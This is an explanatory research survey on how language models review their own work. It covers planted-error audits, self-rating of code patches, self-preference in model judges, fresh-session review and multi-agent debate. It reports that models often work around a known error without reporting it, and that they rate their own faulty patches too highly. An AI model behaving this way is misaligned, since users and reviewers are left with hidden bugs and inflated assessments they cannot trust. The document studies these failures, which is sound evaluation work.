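A model can reach the right answer without mentioning that an earlier step was wrong. This matters in code review, where the developer needs to know about the bug. If a function wrongly counts Saturdays as working days, a reviewer that works out the correct number without reporting the error leaves the bug in place.

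In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how often models named a planted mistake. (They are a different team from the one that wrote *The Calibration Floor*.) They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning, let the model continue for two turns, and kept only the tasks in which it failed to correct the claim. They then told the model to audit its reasoning and explicitly identify any wrong intermediate result before giving its final answer.

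The experiment had five conditions. In the baseline, the false claim appeared only in the model's reasoning. In the other four, an exact copy also appeared in a user message, in a user message beginning with "Wait", in the output of a calculator tool, or in a system message that presented it as a memory. The audit instruction was the same in all five. The experiment covered nine models and three kinds of task, in 12 combinations with 30 tasks each.

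Relabelling significantly increased explicit flagging in 10 of the 12 combinations, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine of these increases remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The largest was for Llama 3.3 70B on logic puzzles, which flagged the claim in none of the 30 tasks at baseline and in 28 when the claim also appeared in a user message. Claude Sonnet 4's flagging rate on arithmetic rose from 53.3% to 93.3%. In the two combinations without a significant increase, the model already flagged at least two thirds of the claims at baseline.

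For two of the models, Chen and colleagues also scored the final answers on the arithmetic tasks.

| Where the false claim appeared | Qwen2.5 72B: flagged | Qwen2.5 72B: right final answer | Llama 3.3 70B: flagged | Llama 3.3 70B: right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the model's reasoning | 16.7% | 76.7% | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| Also in a user message | 43.3% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Also in a user message after "Wait" | 40.0% | 80.0% | 56.7% | 73.3% |
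| Also in calculator output | 43.3% | 76.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Also in a system memory | 70.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 56.7% |

Even in the baseline, the models gave the right final answer in at least 70% of tasks, usually by working around the false claim without rejecting it. Relabelling made them much more likely to flag the claim, but no change in final accuracy was statistically significant. With only 30 tasks per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate gain or loss in accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B's final accuracy was lowest in the condition where it flagged the most claims, possibly because a model that commits to a replacement value sometimes picks a wrong one.

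*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also separates these outcomes. When the experimenters planted an error in a model's reasoning, 27% of the continuations explicitly corrected it, while others silently bypassed it or carried it through to a wrong answer. A test that scores only final answers would count both the corrections and the silent bypasses as successes.

### Pointing at the claim

The relabelled conditions also copied the false claim out of a longer chain of reasoning, which singled out the sentence that needed attention. To test how much this contributed, Chen and colleagues repeated the claim at the same place in the conversation but kept it as part of the model's reasoning. The share of cases in which Qwen2.5 72B flagged the claim rose only from 16.7% to 23.3%, a difference that could be chance. When the second copy was in a system memory instead, the share was 70%, so repetition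 alone does not explain the result.

Other controls make it less clear that the speaker label was responsible. Putting plain brackets around the copied claim raised flagging to 33.3%, and a pair of tags with no speaker label raised it to 40.0%. When the claim was in a system message but a nonsense word replaced "memory", the rate was 30.0%, no higher than with brackets. Replacing "memory" with "retrieved" gave 63.3%, and replacing it with "note" gave 50.0%. For this model, most of the extra effect seems to come from a word suggesting that the claim is stored information, and little from the system label.

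The effect also depended on how the audit request was worded. Across five wordings, the system memory raised Qwen2.5 72B's flagging rate by 6.7 to 53.3 percentage points. The main experiment used the wording with the largest rise. The wording with the smallest rise asked the model to point out any wrong value "by name", and it doubled the baseline flagging rate to 33.3%.

A more suspicious prompt does not necessarily produce a better report. When Chen and colleagues replaced the audit instruction with a warning that previous thoughts might contain errors, flagging fell from 16.7% to 3.3%. A warning about the intermediate arithmetic reduced it to zero. Asking the model to restate its intermediate results and then verify them produced a rate of only 23.3%. The model generally recalculated the answer correctly but did not single out the false claim. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model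 can check the claim but has trouble treating part of its own reasoning as a separate thing to reject. Some of the fall may have occurred because the original instruction asked the model to identify errors explicitly and the two warnings did not.

As in Tsui's tests, some reasoning models had little room to improve. DeepSeek-R1 flagged the false claim in all 57 trials, including the baseline trials. But Qwen3-30B, also with reasoning turned on, flagged it in 53.3% of baseline trials and 83.3% of trials with the system memory.

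### When another speaker's words carry too much weight

Chen and colleagues tested whether a label that makes a model more willing to reject a false claim could also make it more willing to accept one, using tasks that the models had originally solved. Qwen2.5 72B adopted a false claim in its final answer 83.3% of the time when the claim was in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when the claim came only from another source. But when an instruction told the model to treat the memory as true and not to verify it, adoption rose from 3.3% to 70%.

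Ordinary conversations may contain weaker pressure of the same kind. In *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, Pan, Fan and colleagues tested 52 models on conversations in which they could rely on either the user's information or their own. The instruction-tuned open-weight models leaned significantly towards the user's, and commercial models did so to varying degrees. Labelling a claim as the user's can therefore lead a model to agree with it as well as to scrutinise it.

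Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change...*, found both stubbornness and excessive deference in one experiment. Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice supposedly from another model, and then gave a final answer. It changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. But when the advice contradicted a hidden first answer, the model's confidence in that answer fell about 2.6 times as much as the stated accuracy of the advice justified. In a review, an authoring model that reacts this way could resist its own doubts and then give in to another agent's mistaken objection.

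A model can correct an obvious error even when the error is labeled as its own answer. Kumaran and colleagues gave a model a very easy task, picking the even one of two numbers, and then replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model switched away from the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when its real first answer was visible.

### Mistakes in tool use

Most of these experiments used short problems in mathematics and logic. *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to conversations in which a model calls outside software, such as a booking system. Its benchmark, ReflecTool-Bench, has 968 dialogues in 10 subject areas, with 88 software interfaces. The experimenters planted some errors in the user's actions and others in the assistant's.

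In one task, 12 models diagnosed errors in dialogues between other parties. In another, each model had to detect and repair mistakes in its own earlier tool use. The models did much worse on the second task. They also identified users' errors reliably but struggled with assistants' errors.

This fits the results in mathematics, but the comparison is less controlled. Repairing a tool call is harder than diagnosing one, so a lower score on repair may not be due to authorship. Users and assistants also make different kinds of mistakes. A user might leave out a date, while an assistant might send the right date to the wrong system, and the assistant's mistake could be harder to notice no matter who made it.

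### Getting the effect without a second agent

A developer doesn't need a separate agent to change a speaker label. The program that runs the conversation can copy the authoring model's draft into a new user message in the same session and ask for a review. In the experiments with "Wait" and extended reasoning, the authoring model gained much of the same benefit without relabelling. Relabelling may also explain part of the gains that Stav and colleagues reported, because their review prompts did not present the draft as the model's own.

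A step is also easier to examine when the authoring model writes its reasoning in separate pieces. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes one thought at a time, looks for the first mistaken thought and tries again from the last correct one. Models located and corrected errors better with this method, especially larger models. When a checker that had the right answers decided which solutions needed correction, accuracy rose by 20–40% over ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The method still gave a net gain when the model worked alone.

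When a separate agent attacks a draft, the draft is already labelled as external because it arrives in a user message or a tool result. For a model without extended reasoning, that label could determine whether it reports an error or silently works around it. A team that gets more error reports from a separate attacker should therefore test the authoring model on its own draft, labelled as external, before crediting the second agent.

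The experimenters who did the relabelling also knew which claim was false, an advantage that neither arrangement has in practice. An authoring model would have to relabel its whole draft or first guess where the mistake was. Chen and colleagues suggest using disagreement between several attempts, or a separate checker, to pick out suspect claims. They did not test how often a model would reject a correct claim picked out this way. If it often did, flagging more claims would also produce more false alarms.

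Changing the speaker label also removes nothing from the context window. If the user pastes the working-days function into a new message in the original session, the authoring model's mistaken reasoning about weekdays remains a few messages earlier.

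## Reviewing inside or outside the conversation that produced the work

Reviewing in a fresh session both changes the speaker label and removes the production history. Some researchers have compared it with review in the original session by checking whether the reviewer rated good work higher than bad work. Others have counted the errors the reviewer found.

### Three ways of asking for a rating

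Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models rate work in three formats:

- **Same turn:** the model writes the work and rates it in a single response.
- **Previous turn:** the work stands in an assistant message, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Fresh context:** a new conversation presents the work in a user message, normally without saying who wrote it.

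In one experiment, Khullar and colleagues used SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects. The model received a description of the problem and the relevant files, and wrote a patch (a set of changes to the code). It then rated, on a scale up to 10, how likely the patch was to be correct. The project's own tests showed whether the patch worked. The researchers picked problems that an older Llama model had failed to solve, so that faulty patches would be common enough to study.

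They measured the quality of the ratings with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. A reviewer that always rates working patches higher than faulty ones scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0.5.

Suppose a reviewer gives two working patches 9 and 6, and two faulty patches 7 and 3. There are four ways to pair a working patch with a faulty one. The working patch has the higher rating in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. If the reviewer added a point to every rating, the order would stay the same and so would the AUROC. But if it raised only the lowest rating, from 3 to 8, the working patch would have the higher rating in just two of the four pairs, and the AUROC would fall to 0.5.

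### Higher ratings for faulty patches

GPT-5 rated its own patches with an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format, and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Its chance of ranking a faulty patch above a working one was therefore about 1%, 8%, and 11%, respectively.

The AUROC fell because the ratings of faulty patches rose more than those of working patches. A ceiling may account for part of this, since a working patch already rated 9 can gain only one point. Either way, if a program accepts every patch rated 7 or higher, inflated ratings let more faulty code through.

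These AUROC figures cover only one authoring model. Khullar and colleagues tested 10 models and found that, on average, code ratings were most inflated when a model rated its own patches, but the inflation did not appear for every model on every task. They seem to attribute the two lower scores to Claude Sonnet 4 in the main text, but name GPT-5 as both author and reviewer in the caption to their plot of the ratings.

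For comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same GPT-5 patches. Its AUROC was 0.99 even when the patches appeared in an assistant message as if it had written them. GPT-5 also rated its own patches almost perfectly in a fresh context. So the inflation occurred only when a model had written the code and the conversation also marked the code as its own.

In Tsui's tests, the assistant label mattered even for planted mistakes, but nobody had asked those models to check the work. The label may mainly affect whether a model starts looking for mistakes.

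The result also shows that GPT-5 had the knowledge to tell its good patches from its bad ones. But an AUROC of 0.99 is very high for a model judging code, and the faulty patches in this sample may have been easy to recognise. The drop could be larger or smaller for subtler failures.

A developer could easily miss the problem in testing. A team would normally test a reviewer on a fixed set of patches from people or other models, and on such a set the previous-turn format looks as good as a fresh context, with 0.99 for both. The weakness appears only when the reviewer rates what it has just written.

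### Saying who wrote the code

If knowing who the author was caused the inflation, telling a reviewer "you wrote this" in a fresh context should cause it too. Khullar and colleagues tested this with a different set of patches, in which they had induced security flaws, and asked for ratings of risk instead of correctness. They told the reviewer that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other across the three conditions, on a 10-point scale. When the same kind of patch appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier output, the risk ratings dropped much further.

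They also varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating these insecure patches. More reasoning reduced the inflation in some cases, but not consistently. This evidence is narrower than the AUROC figures because it covers only one model and only security ratings. It still suggests that developers shouldn't rely on a longer reasoning budget to make up for reviewing in the original session. By contrast, the blind spot for planted errors mostly disappeared in reasoning models.

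Statements about authorship sometimes have a stronger effect. In Kumaran and colleagues' test with city latitudes, Gemma 3 12B seldom switched answers when its first answer was visible. In a further test, the experimenters told it that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. It then switched in 33.2% of cases with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, a difference that could be chance. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model was favoring its own answer, rather than any answer it was shown.

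### Self-preference

Models can also favour their own writing over someone else's, which researchers call self-preference. In a test of self-preference, the model compares its own text with another text. Khullar and colleagues measured a different effect by keeping the patch the same and changing where it appeared in the conversation.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, defined self-preference as a model rating its own text above other text when human judges see no difference in quality. They found it was stronger in models better at recognising their own text. Reviewing in a fresh session wouldn't necessarily remove it, because the draft would still be in the model's own style.

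Hiding the author's name doesn't remove a model's bias toward its own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a test in which eight models ranked answers to medical questions. Each ranked its own answer more favourably than outside models did. The bias shrank by about 8% when the experimenters revealed who had written each answer. The models also favoured answers from their own model family about as much as their own, so using another model from the same family as the reviewer might not help.

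#### When the preference is justified

A good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated this from bias by using mathematics, factual questions and code, which have known right answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, and each saw every pair in both orders. The preference is justified if the model picks its own answer and only that answer is right.

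The more accurate models preferred their own answers more often, and usually with good reason. On mathematics, when exactly one answer in a pair was right and Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own, its own was right about 97% of the time. On the other two kinds of task, the figures for the largest Qwen and Llama models were between 81% and 89%.

But when Qwen2.5-72B's own mathematics answer was the wrong one, the model still preferred it 86% of the time. Both results can be true at once. Suppose a model is right in 96 of 100 pairs and the other model is right in the remaining 4. If it picks its own answer in 95 of the 96 and in 3 of the 4, then 95 of those 98 picks are correct. But it has still picked its own answer in three of the four cases where it was wrong, and those are the cases a reviewer most needs to catch.

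Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most of this apparent bias is ordinary error on hard questions. A model that gets a question wrong probably finds it hard, so it may also misjudge other answers to it. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge favoured the substitute just as often, it was making an ordinary mistake rather than favouring its own work.

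Across reproductions of four earlier studies, such mistakes accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and in 44% of the experiments no self-preference remained. On reading comprehension, for instance, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3%, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. The difference was larger for Gemma 2 9B on a test of general helpfulness, at 22.9 points out of 43.5. So some of the self-preference is real, but much less than was measured.

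Chen, Wei and colleagues also found that judges that reasoned at length before voting backed their own wrong answers less often, but Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of a benefit after applying their control. Longer reasoning may simply make a model better at hard questions, regardless of who wrote the answers it is judging.

An attacker examining one draft has no rival text to compare it with, so self-preference matters less there than at the next step, when the author has to choose between its own version and someone else's proposed repair.

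### Finding planted errors in a fresh session

Ratings show whether a reviewer knows that work is bad, but a developer usually needs to know what is wrong with it. Song's Cross-Context Review experiment, with 150 planted errors in 30 pieces of work, measured this. Each piece contained one error of each of five types:

- a false fact
- an internal contradiction
- a problem in the setting where people would use the work
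- something a reader could misunderstand
- a missing part

One of the functions calculated working days, and its planted false fact was the Saturday bug.

Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed all 30 pieces under four conditions, three times each. The table gives Song's F1 scores for each run, with average precision and recall.

| Review | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
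| Fresh session, work only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| Original session, one review | 25.7% | 28.6% | excluded | 27.1% | 26.2% | 28.3% |
| Fresh session, work and original request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.8% |
| Original session, second review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% | 21.0% | 22.7% |

In the first version of the paper, Song concluded that a fresh session given only the work beat all three alternatives. The statistical tests for this claim used only the first run, in which the fresh session scored 11.5 points more than a single review in the original session. In the second version, Song used all the usable runs. The fresh session's lead over the single review shrank to 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant, and Song withdrew the claim. The fresh session made fewer false reports, but it also found slightly fewer of the planted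 errors.

Song kept the claim that a fresh session beats a second review in the original session, by 28.6% to 21.7%. The difference remains statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but about nine tenths of it comes from the first run. In the second run the fresh session led by 2.5 points, and in the third it was 0.2 points behind.

The prompts may have contributed too. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a later study that adds reviewers from other companies, gives the wording specified for each condition. The fresh session and the single self-review had the same instructions. The prompt for the second review included a warning that the model might have missed something and an instruction to focus on parts it had not pointed out before. A model that followed that instruction would leave out correct findings from its first review and look for weaker ones.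 That could lower both recall and precision even if the production history had no effect.

### The excluded run and the language of the reviews

Song could not confirm that the error descriptions in the third run of the single self-review were a reviewer's unedited findings, and therefore excluded that run. All the reviews in the table ran inside Claude Code, where a main session copied the findings into data files and did not keep the reviewers' original output. In the excluded run, 92% of the error descriptions also appeared word for word in the script that created the files.

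That run had the lowest score of the three, so excluding it raised the average for a single self-review from 24.6% to 27.1%. With the run included, the fresh session's lead would be 4 points, which still would not be significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The remaining runs also lack original output, and Song describes them as unverified.

Language also complicates the comparison. The work and the descriptions of the planted errors were in Korean, but the reviews could be in any language. According to the later study, 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English, while reviews in the other conditions were mostly in Korean. Claude may reason better in English, which would favour the fresh session. But the scoring program compared the words of each finding with the Korean descriptions, so it may have missed correct findings written in English. Song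 could not tell which effect was larger.

### Why the scores are so low

Even the best condition found only about a quarter of the planted errors. The fresh session caught 48% of the false facts but only 13% of the problems with the setting and 19% of the missing parts. It did better on code, with an F1 of 40.7%, than on technical documents (24.5%) or presentation scripts (20.7%). A wrong number is easier to point out than an important omission from a talk, which reviewers can reasonably disagree about.

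The scoring adds its own errors. The program gave each finding points for its location, for words it shared with the description of a planted error, and for naming the right type of error. A finding needed 2 points to count, and the exact line number alone was worth 3. A reviewer could therefore get credit for a mistaken complaint about the right line, or lose credit for describing a planted error in unexpected words. Song did not check the matches by hand, so the scores are more useful for comparing the conditions than for judging how good Claude is at reviewing.

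Song also measured how much pairs of reviews overlapped in the errors they found, dividing the number of planted errors that both reviews found by the number that at least one found. The overlap averaged 59.9% between a fresh session and a self-review, 52.2% between two fresh sessions, and 61.8% between two self-reviews. If the production history hid particular errors from the authoring model, a fresh session and a self-review should have overlapped less than two reviews of the same kind. They did not, so the fresh session seems to have found much the same errors as the self-review.

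This effect is weaker than the one in GPT-5's ratings. One possible reason is that asking for a list of errors, with a location and grounds for each, makes the model search the work whether it is inside or outside the original conversation, while asking for a number lets it approve the work without examining it closely. But the two experiments used different models and tasks, and no one has tested this explanation directly.

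Song also used fresh sessions to review the manuscript of the original paper, which contained natural errors. One session reported 15 errors, including contradictions between numbers in the abstract and the results. A later session found that 7 of the 15 references had wrong or invented author names, which the earlier session had missed. These examples show that a fresh reviewer can catch serious mistakes, but Song reports no self-review of the manuscript, so we can't tell whether the original session would have missed them.

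### What the reviewer no longer sees

The main argument for a fresh session is that it prevents anchoring, in which an early judgement pulls later ones towards it. For example, the model that wrote the working-days function may accept its earlier reasoning without checking how Python numbers the days.

A reviewer can also become anchored to its own earlier judgements. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a model that assessed criticisms of scientific papers, taking all the criticisms of each paper in a single conversation. When several reviewers of one paper raised similar concerns about replication, the model rated every concern significant, with almost the same reasoning each time, while experts consistently considered them only marginally significant. In another case, the model decided that a reviewer had read the wrong paper and applied this theory to each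 of that reviewer's remaining points. Starting the attacker in a fresh session doesn't prevent this anchoring if it then judges one piece of work after another in that session.

A fresh session also gives the model less text to read. Song cites Nelson Liu and colleagues, who found that models make better use of information at the beginning and end of a long text than in the middle, and Hong and colleagues, who found that the performance of 18 models declined as their input grew. After hours of work on a program, the code under review may be a small part of the context window.

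Neither Song nor Khullar and colleagues really tested the effect of a long session history. Song's model produced each piece of work from a fixed prompt, so the original sessions were probably short. Khullar and colleagues studied patches that a model wrote in one go, and they name the lack of longer, more realistic sessions as a limitation. If long histories do the most harm, these experiments understate the value of reviewing in a fresh session.

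### What the reviewer no longer knows

The production history is also useful because it records what the user asked for, what the author tried, which tests failed and what the author assumed. A reviewer without it may report a deliberate choice as a bug.

*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of giving a reviewer the record of how the author worked. Three coding models each attempted 113 programming tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the results in separate sessions, using two review programs. It could always see the changes and the rest of the code, and in some conditions it also received the record of the coding model's work.

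A model compared each attempt with a reference solution and wrote comments on what was wrong. These 882 comments served as the list of what the reviewer ought to find. When Luo and colleagues tried this procedure on human-reviewed code, it reproduced 81% of the human reviewers' comments. The table shows the average share of the 882 comments that the reviews recovered.

| What the reviewer had besides the code | Recall |
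|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0% |
| The full record | 25.9% |
| The full record, to read after a first look at the code | 27.1% |
| The full record, with notes made from it before reading the code | 27.8% |
| Only the messages from the user and the author | 29.0% |
| A list of questions, each linked to evidence in the record | 30.4% |

In one example, the record helped a reviewer find a bug. The author was adding a feature to a Python library that converts raw data into structured objects. Developers can supply their own conversion functions, and the author noted that the new feature would still use them. The reviewer read this and tested it with a function that always returned 999. The new feature returned 1 because it had bypassed the function. Nothing was obviously wrong with the code, but the author's claim gave the reviewer something specific to check.

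The full record was less useful than the messages alone, even though the messages left out every command and test result. When the full record was available, the reviewer opened only about 10% of the text. With the list of questions, the reviewer recovered 7.3 percentage points more of the comments than with the code alone. It made only about 2.5% more reports in total, so the gain didn't come from simply reporting more.

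Part of the gain may have come from the user's request, because every version of the record included a description of the task and the reviewer that saw only the code did not receive one. Almost all the listed questions also cited later events, but that does not show how well the reviewer would have done with the request alone.

In Song's experiment, giving the fresh session the request did not help. Its F1 was 23.8% with the request and 28.6% without it, although this difference is not significant once all runs are included. Even for missing parts, where a list of requirements should be most useful, the reviewer caught 13% with the request and 19% without it. The pieces of work were short and their purpose was fairly clear. Requirements probably matter more in a large project, where the code alone doesn't show what the user wanted.

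Luo and colleagues' results weakly suggest that a model gains less from a record of its own work. With both review programs, the full record raised recall for code by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but recall fell slightly for code by GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as the reviewer. That would fit with anchoring, since the reviewer was reading arguments it would have made itself. But recall fell by only two comments out of 185 with one program and one comment with the other, and the list of questions still helped a little, so this may be chance.

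*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of the record more cleanly, because the reviewer always received the task description. Seven models did the original work. Another model, Qwen3.7-Plus, reviewed it in a fresh context, and the authoring model then revised it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, giving the reviewer the authoring model's full record raised the average improvement from 5.9 to 8.4 points with one set of instructions and from 6.9 to 9.5 with another. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench problems, it raised the improvement from 5.1 to 6.1 points with the first set but lowered it from 6.6 to 3.9 with the second.

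On a third set of tasks, such as building playable games and interactive charts, the record made the reviews less useful. Human raters preferred the revised work to the unreviewed version by 21.2 points when the reviewer had seen only the task and the changes, and by 13.2 points when it had also seen the record. The gap narrowed to about 2 points when the reviewer had to look at the finished product. A reviewer with the record may have relied on the author's account of the product instead of inspecting it.

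These results don't support giving every reviewer either the whole conversation or only the work. The requirements and the author's specific claims can both be useful, if the reviewer treats the claims as things to test. In Luo and colleagues' study, reading the code first and the record afterwards worked better than reading the code alone, but worse than the three methods that selected material from the record before the review, even though reading in that order should let the reviewer form its own opinion before seeing the author's.

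### The cost of a fresh session

A model processes everything in its context window, so a short review session can use fewer tokens than another message in a long one. Song estimates that a fresh review takes about 5,000 tokens, compared with 50,000 or more in a typical production session. These figures are rough because Song did not record token counts for the Claude reviews.

Rereading a long conversation costs less than its length suggests, because providers can store the results of processing it and charge less when the next message reuses them, which is called caching. At the prices Zhang and colleagues list for Qwen3.7-Max, a million input tokens cost $1.79 when new and $0.36 when cached. Rereading a cached conversation of 50,000 tokens would then cost about 1.8 cents, and reading 5,000 new tokens in a fresh session about 0.9 cents. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, which has a steeper discount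 for cached input, the conversation would cost 0.7 cents and the fresh session 0.9. In both cases, the provider also charges for the review the model writes, which is often the larger part of the cost.

A fresh reviewer may also need to read much more than the work itself. To judge a change to a large program, it has to find and open other files that the author has already read. A reviewer of scientific papers would have to reread the whole paper for every criticism if each criticism had its own session. Giving the reviewer the author's record adds more reading, and in Zhang and colleagues' coding tests, reviews with the record cost 29–43% more than reviews without it.

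The largest expense of a review can be the work that follows the request. Zhang and colleagues also tested designs in which the authoring model had to recheck its own work before finishing. When the software rejected the model's first attempt to finish and told it to continue, the model often took a dozen or more further steps in the original session. Total costs rose to 1.5 to 1.8 times those of working without a check, and accuracy rose by 2.1 to 6.2 points, depending on the design and the set of tasks.

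With a separate reviewer in a fresh context, accuracy rose by 3.9 to 9.5 points, and the total cost, including the author's revisions, was at most 1.25 times the cost without a check. These results can't be attributed to the fresh context alone, because the reviewer was also a different model, cheaper than most of the author models. The reviewer could run its own tests but not change the work, so the author resumed with a specific fault to fix instead of a general instruction to keep going.

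## Telling a copy to attack, and debate between copies

A developer can tell either the model that wrote a draft or a fresh copy of that model to attack the draft or to give a balanced assessment. An instruction to attack adds no knowledge, so if it helps, it must do so by changing how the model uses what it already knows.

### The argument for an opponent

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known argument for assigning an opponent. It describes a failure called degeneration of thought, in which a model that is confident in an answer produces no new ideas when it reflects on it, even if the answer is wrong. The paper attributes this failure to biases from training that distort the model's view of its answer, resistance to changing its position, and a lack of outside feedback. An opponent whose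 job is to disagree has to look for an alternative, and its objections give the authoring model something new to respond to.

One of their examples asks how many times a small circle turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle three times as wide. Dividing the circumferences gives 3, but the right answer is 4, because the trip around the large circle adds a turn. When the model reflected on its answer of 3, it listed reasons why that answer was right. In a debate, the copy assigned to disagree pointed out the extra turn, and the judge accepted 4.

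Liang and colleagues also had models continue for five rounds and marked by hand whether each answer disagreed with the previous one. Models reflecting alone rarely disagreed with themselves. In translation tests, a score for how much the later version differed from the first was 19.3 with reflection and 49.7 with debate. Part of that gap comes from the prompt, which told one debater to disagree. The rate of ambiguity errors, which is better evidence of whether the disagreement was useful, fell only from 29.0% to 24.8%.

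Models don't always keep their first answers, and GPT-3.5 lost accuracy on CommonSenseQA because it abandoned too many correct ones. A second copy doesn't necessarily bring new ideas, either. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model work in turn on competition mathematics, with the same prompt and a shared history. When the copies got no outside verdict, Gemma 4 31B kept a single answer throughout in 84.5% of the runs that began with a wrong answer. gpt-oss-120b did so in only 20.8%, so the tendency to settle on an answer varies widely between models.

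### A debate step by step

The debate that Liang and colleagues designed uses three copies of one model, two as debaters and one as judge:

1. Both debaters receive the question. Their prompt describes a debate competition in which they need not fully agree, because the aim is to find the correct answer.
2. The first debater gives an answer with reasons.
3. The second debater reads this. Its prompt states that it disagrees with the first debater's points, and asks for its own reasons and answer.
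4. The judge reads the exchange and decides whether it has produced the correct answer. If so, the debate ends.
5. Otherwise the debaters go again, with everything so far in view. After three rounds at most, the judge has to pick an answer from the record.

Liang and colleagues tested this on 200 arithmetic questions with tempting wrong answers. GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% alone, 27.5% with self-critique, 29.5% when it took the most common of several answers, and 37.0% with debate. On Chinese sentences with ambiguous words, professional translators rated GPT-3.5's translations 3.14 out of 5 without review, 3.43 after self-critique and 3.78 after debate. The judge chose the second debater's answer more often than the first's, by 104 to 87 with GPT-3.5 in all three roles and by 124 to 67 with GPT-4. This fits the idea that the first debater makes the tempting mistake and the second corrects it.

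Du, Li and colleagues (2023) published a different design in the same month, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Three copies of ChatGPT answer separately. Then, in each of two rounds, every copy reads the other two answers and updates its own, without being required to object. Du and colleagues reported significant improvements on reasoning tasks, including a sample of 100 GSM8K problems.

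Researchers call both designs multi-agent debate, but only the first has an attacker. Most of the later tests used designs closer to the second, so they measure what copies gain by exchanging answers and are weaker evidence about the effect of telling a copy to attack.

### The same number of responses

A debate uses several responses per question, and extra responses can help even without debate. Debate is therefore usually compared with majority voting, also called self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question several times in separate sessions and a program picks the most common answer. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) points out that neither of the two original studies gave the alternatives an equal budget.

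Huang and colleagues did so for the design without an attacker. They gave GPT-3.5 the same prompts that Du and colleagues used, but tested it on all 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set.

| Responses per problem | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% (one round) |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% (two rounds) |

A single response scored 76.7%. One round of debate, which used six responses, beat a vote over three, the comparison made in the original study. A second round added three more responses per problem without improving accuracy. With nine responses each, the vote beat the debate by 5.2 points, or about 69 problems. Huang and colleagues concluded that the debate had worked as another way of selecting among several answers, with the model choosing instead of a vote count.

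Counting responses also understates how much more compute and time debate takes than voting. Each later round of debate has to process a growing transcript, while the separate answers for a vote can all run at once from a short prompt.

### Why voting is hard to beat

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, and only one wrong answer is possible. If its attempts are independent, the majority answer is right 78% of the time with three attempts and 90% of the time with nine. Voting is more reliable when there are several possible wrong answers. A right answer that comes up in 40% of attempts will usually win if the other 60% are spread across six mistakes.

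By the same arithmetic, voting lowers accuracy when the model's most common answer is wrong. If the model has a 40% chance of being right and always makes the same mistake otherwise, a vote over nine attempts is right only 27% of the time. An opponent could help on such questions in a way that voting can't, and Liang and colleagues chose arithmetic questions that invite this kind of mistake. Voting raised GPT-3.5's score on them by only 3.5 points, while debate raised it by 11.

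That comparison may still be unfair to voting. The budgets were not equal, since a three-round debate takes about nine responses. Liang and colleagues also report running their experiments at temperature 0, where a model produces nearly the same text each time. If they generated the answers for the vote this way, those answers differed little from one another.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, used a mathematical model to explain why exchanging answers might add nothing on average. In the model, each copy has a weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the copy adds one to an answer's weight for every copy that gave that answer.

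Say that five copies each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five answer correctly. Adding those answers gives weights of 9 and 6, and 9 out of 15 is again 60%. If four happen to be right, the share rises to 67%, and if only two are, it falls to 53%. In general, if p is the share of weight on the right answer, S the total weight and N the number of answers each copy reads, including its own, the expected share after a round is:

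(pS + pN) / (S + N) = p

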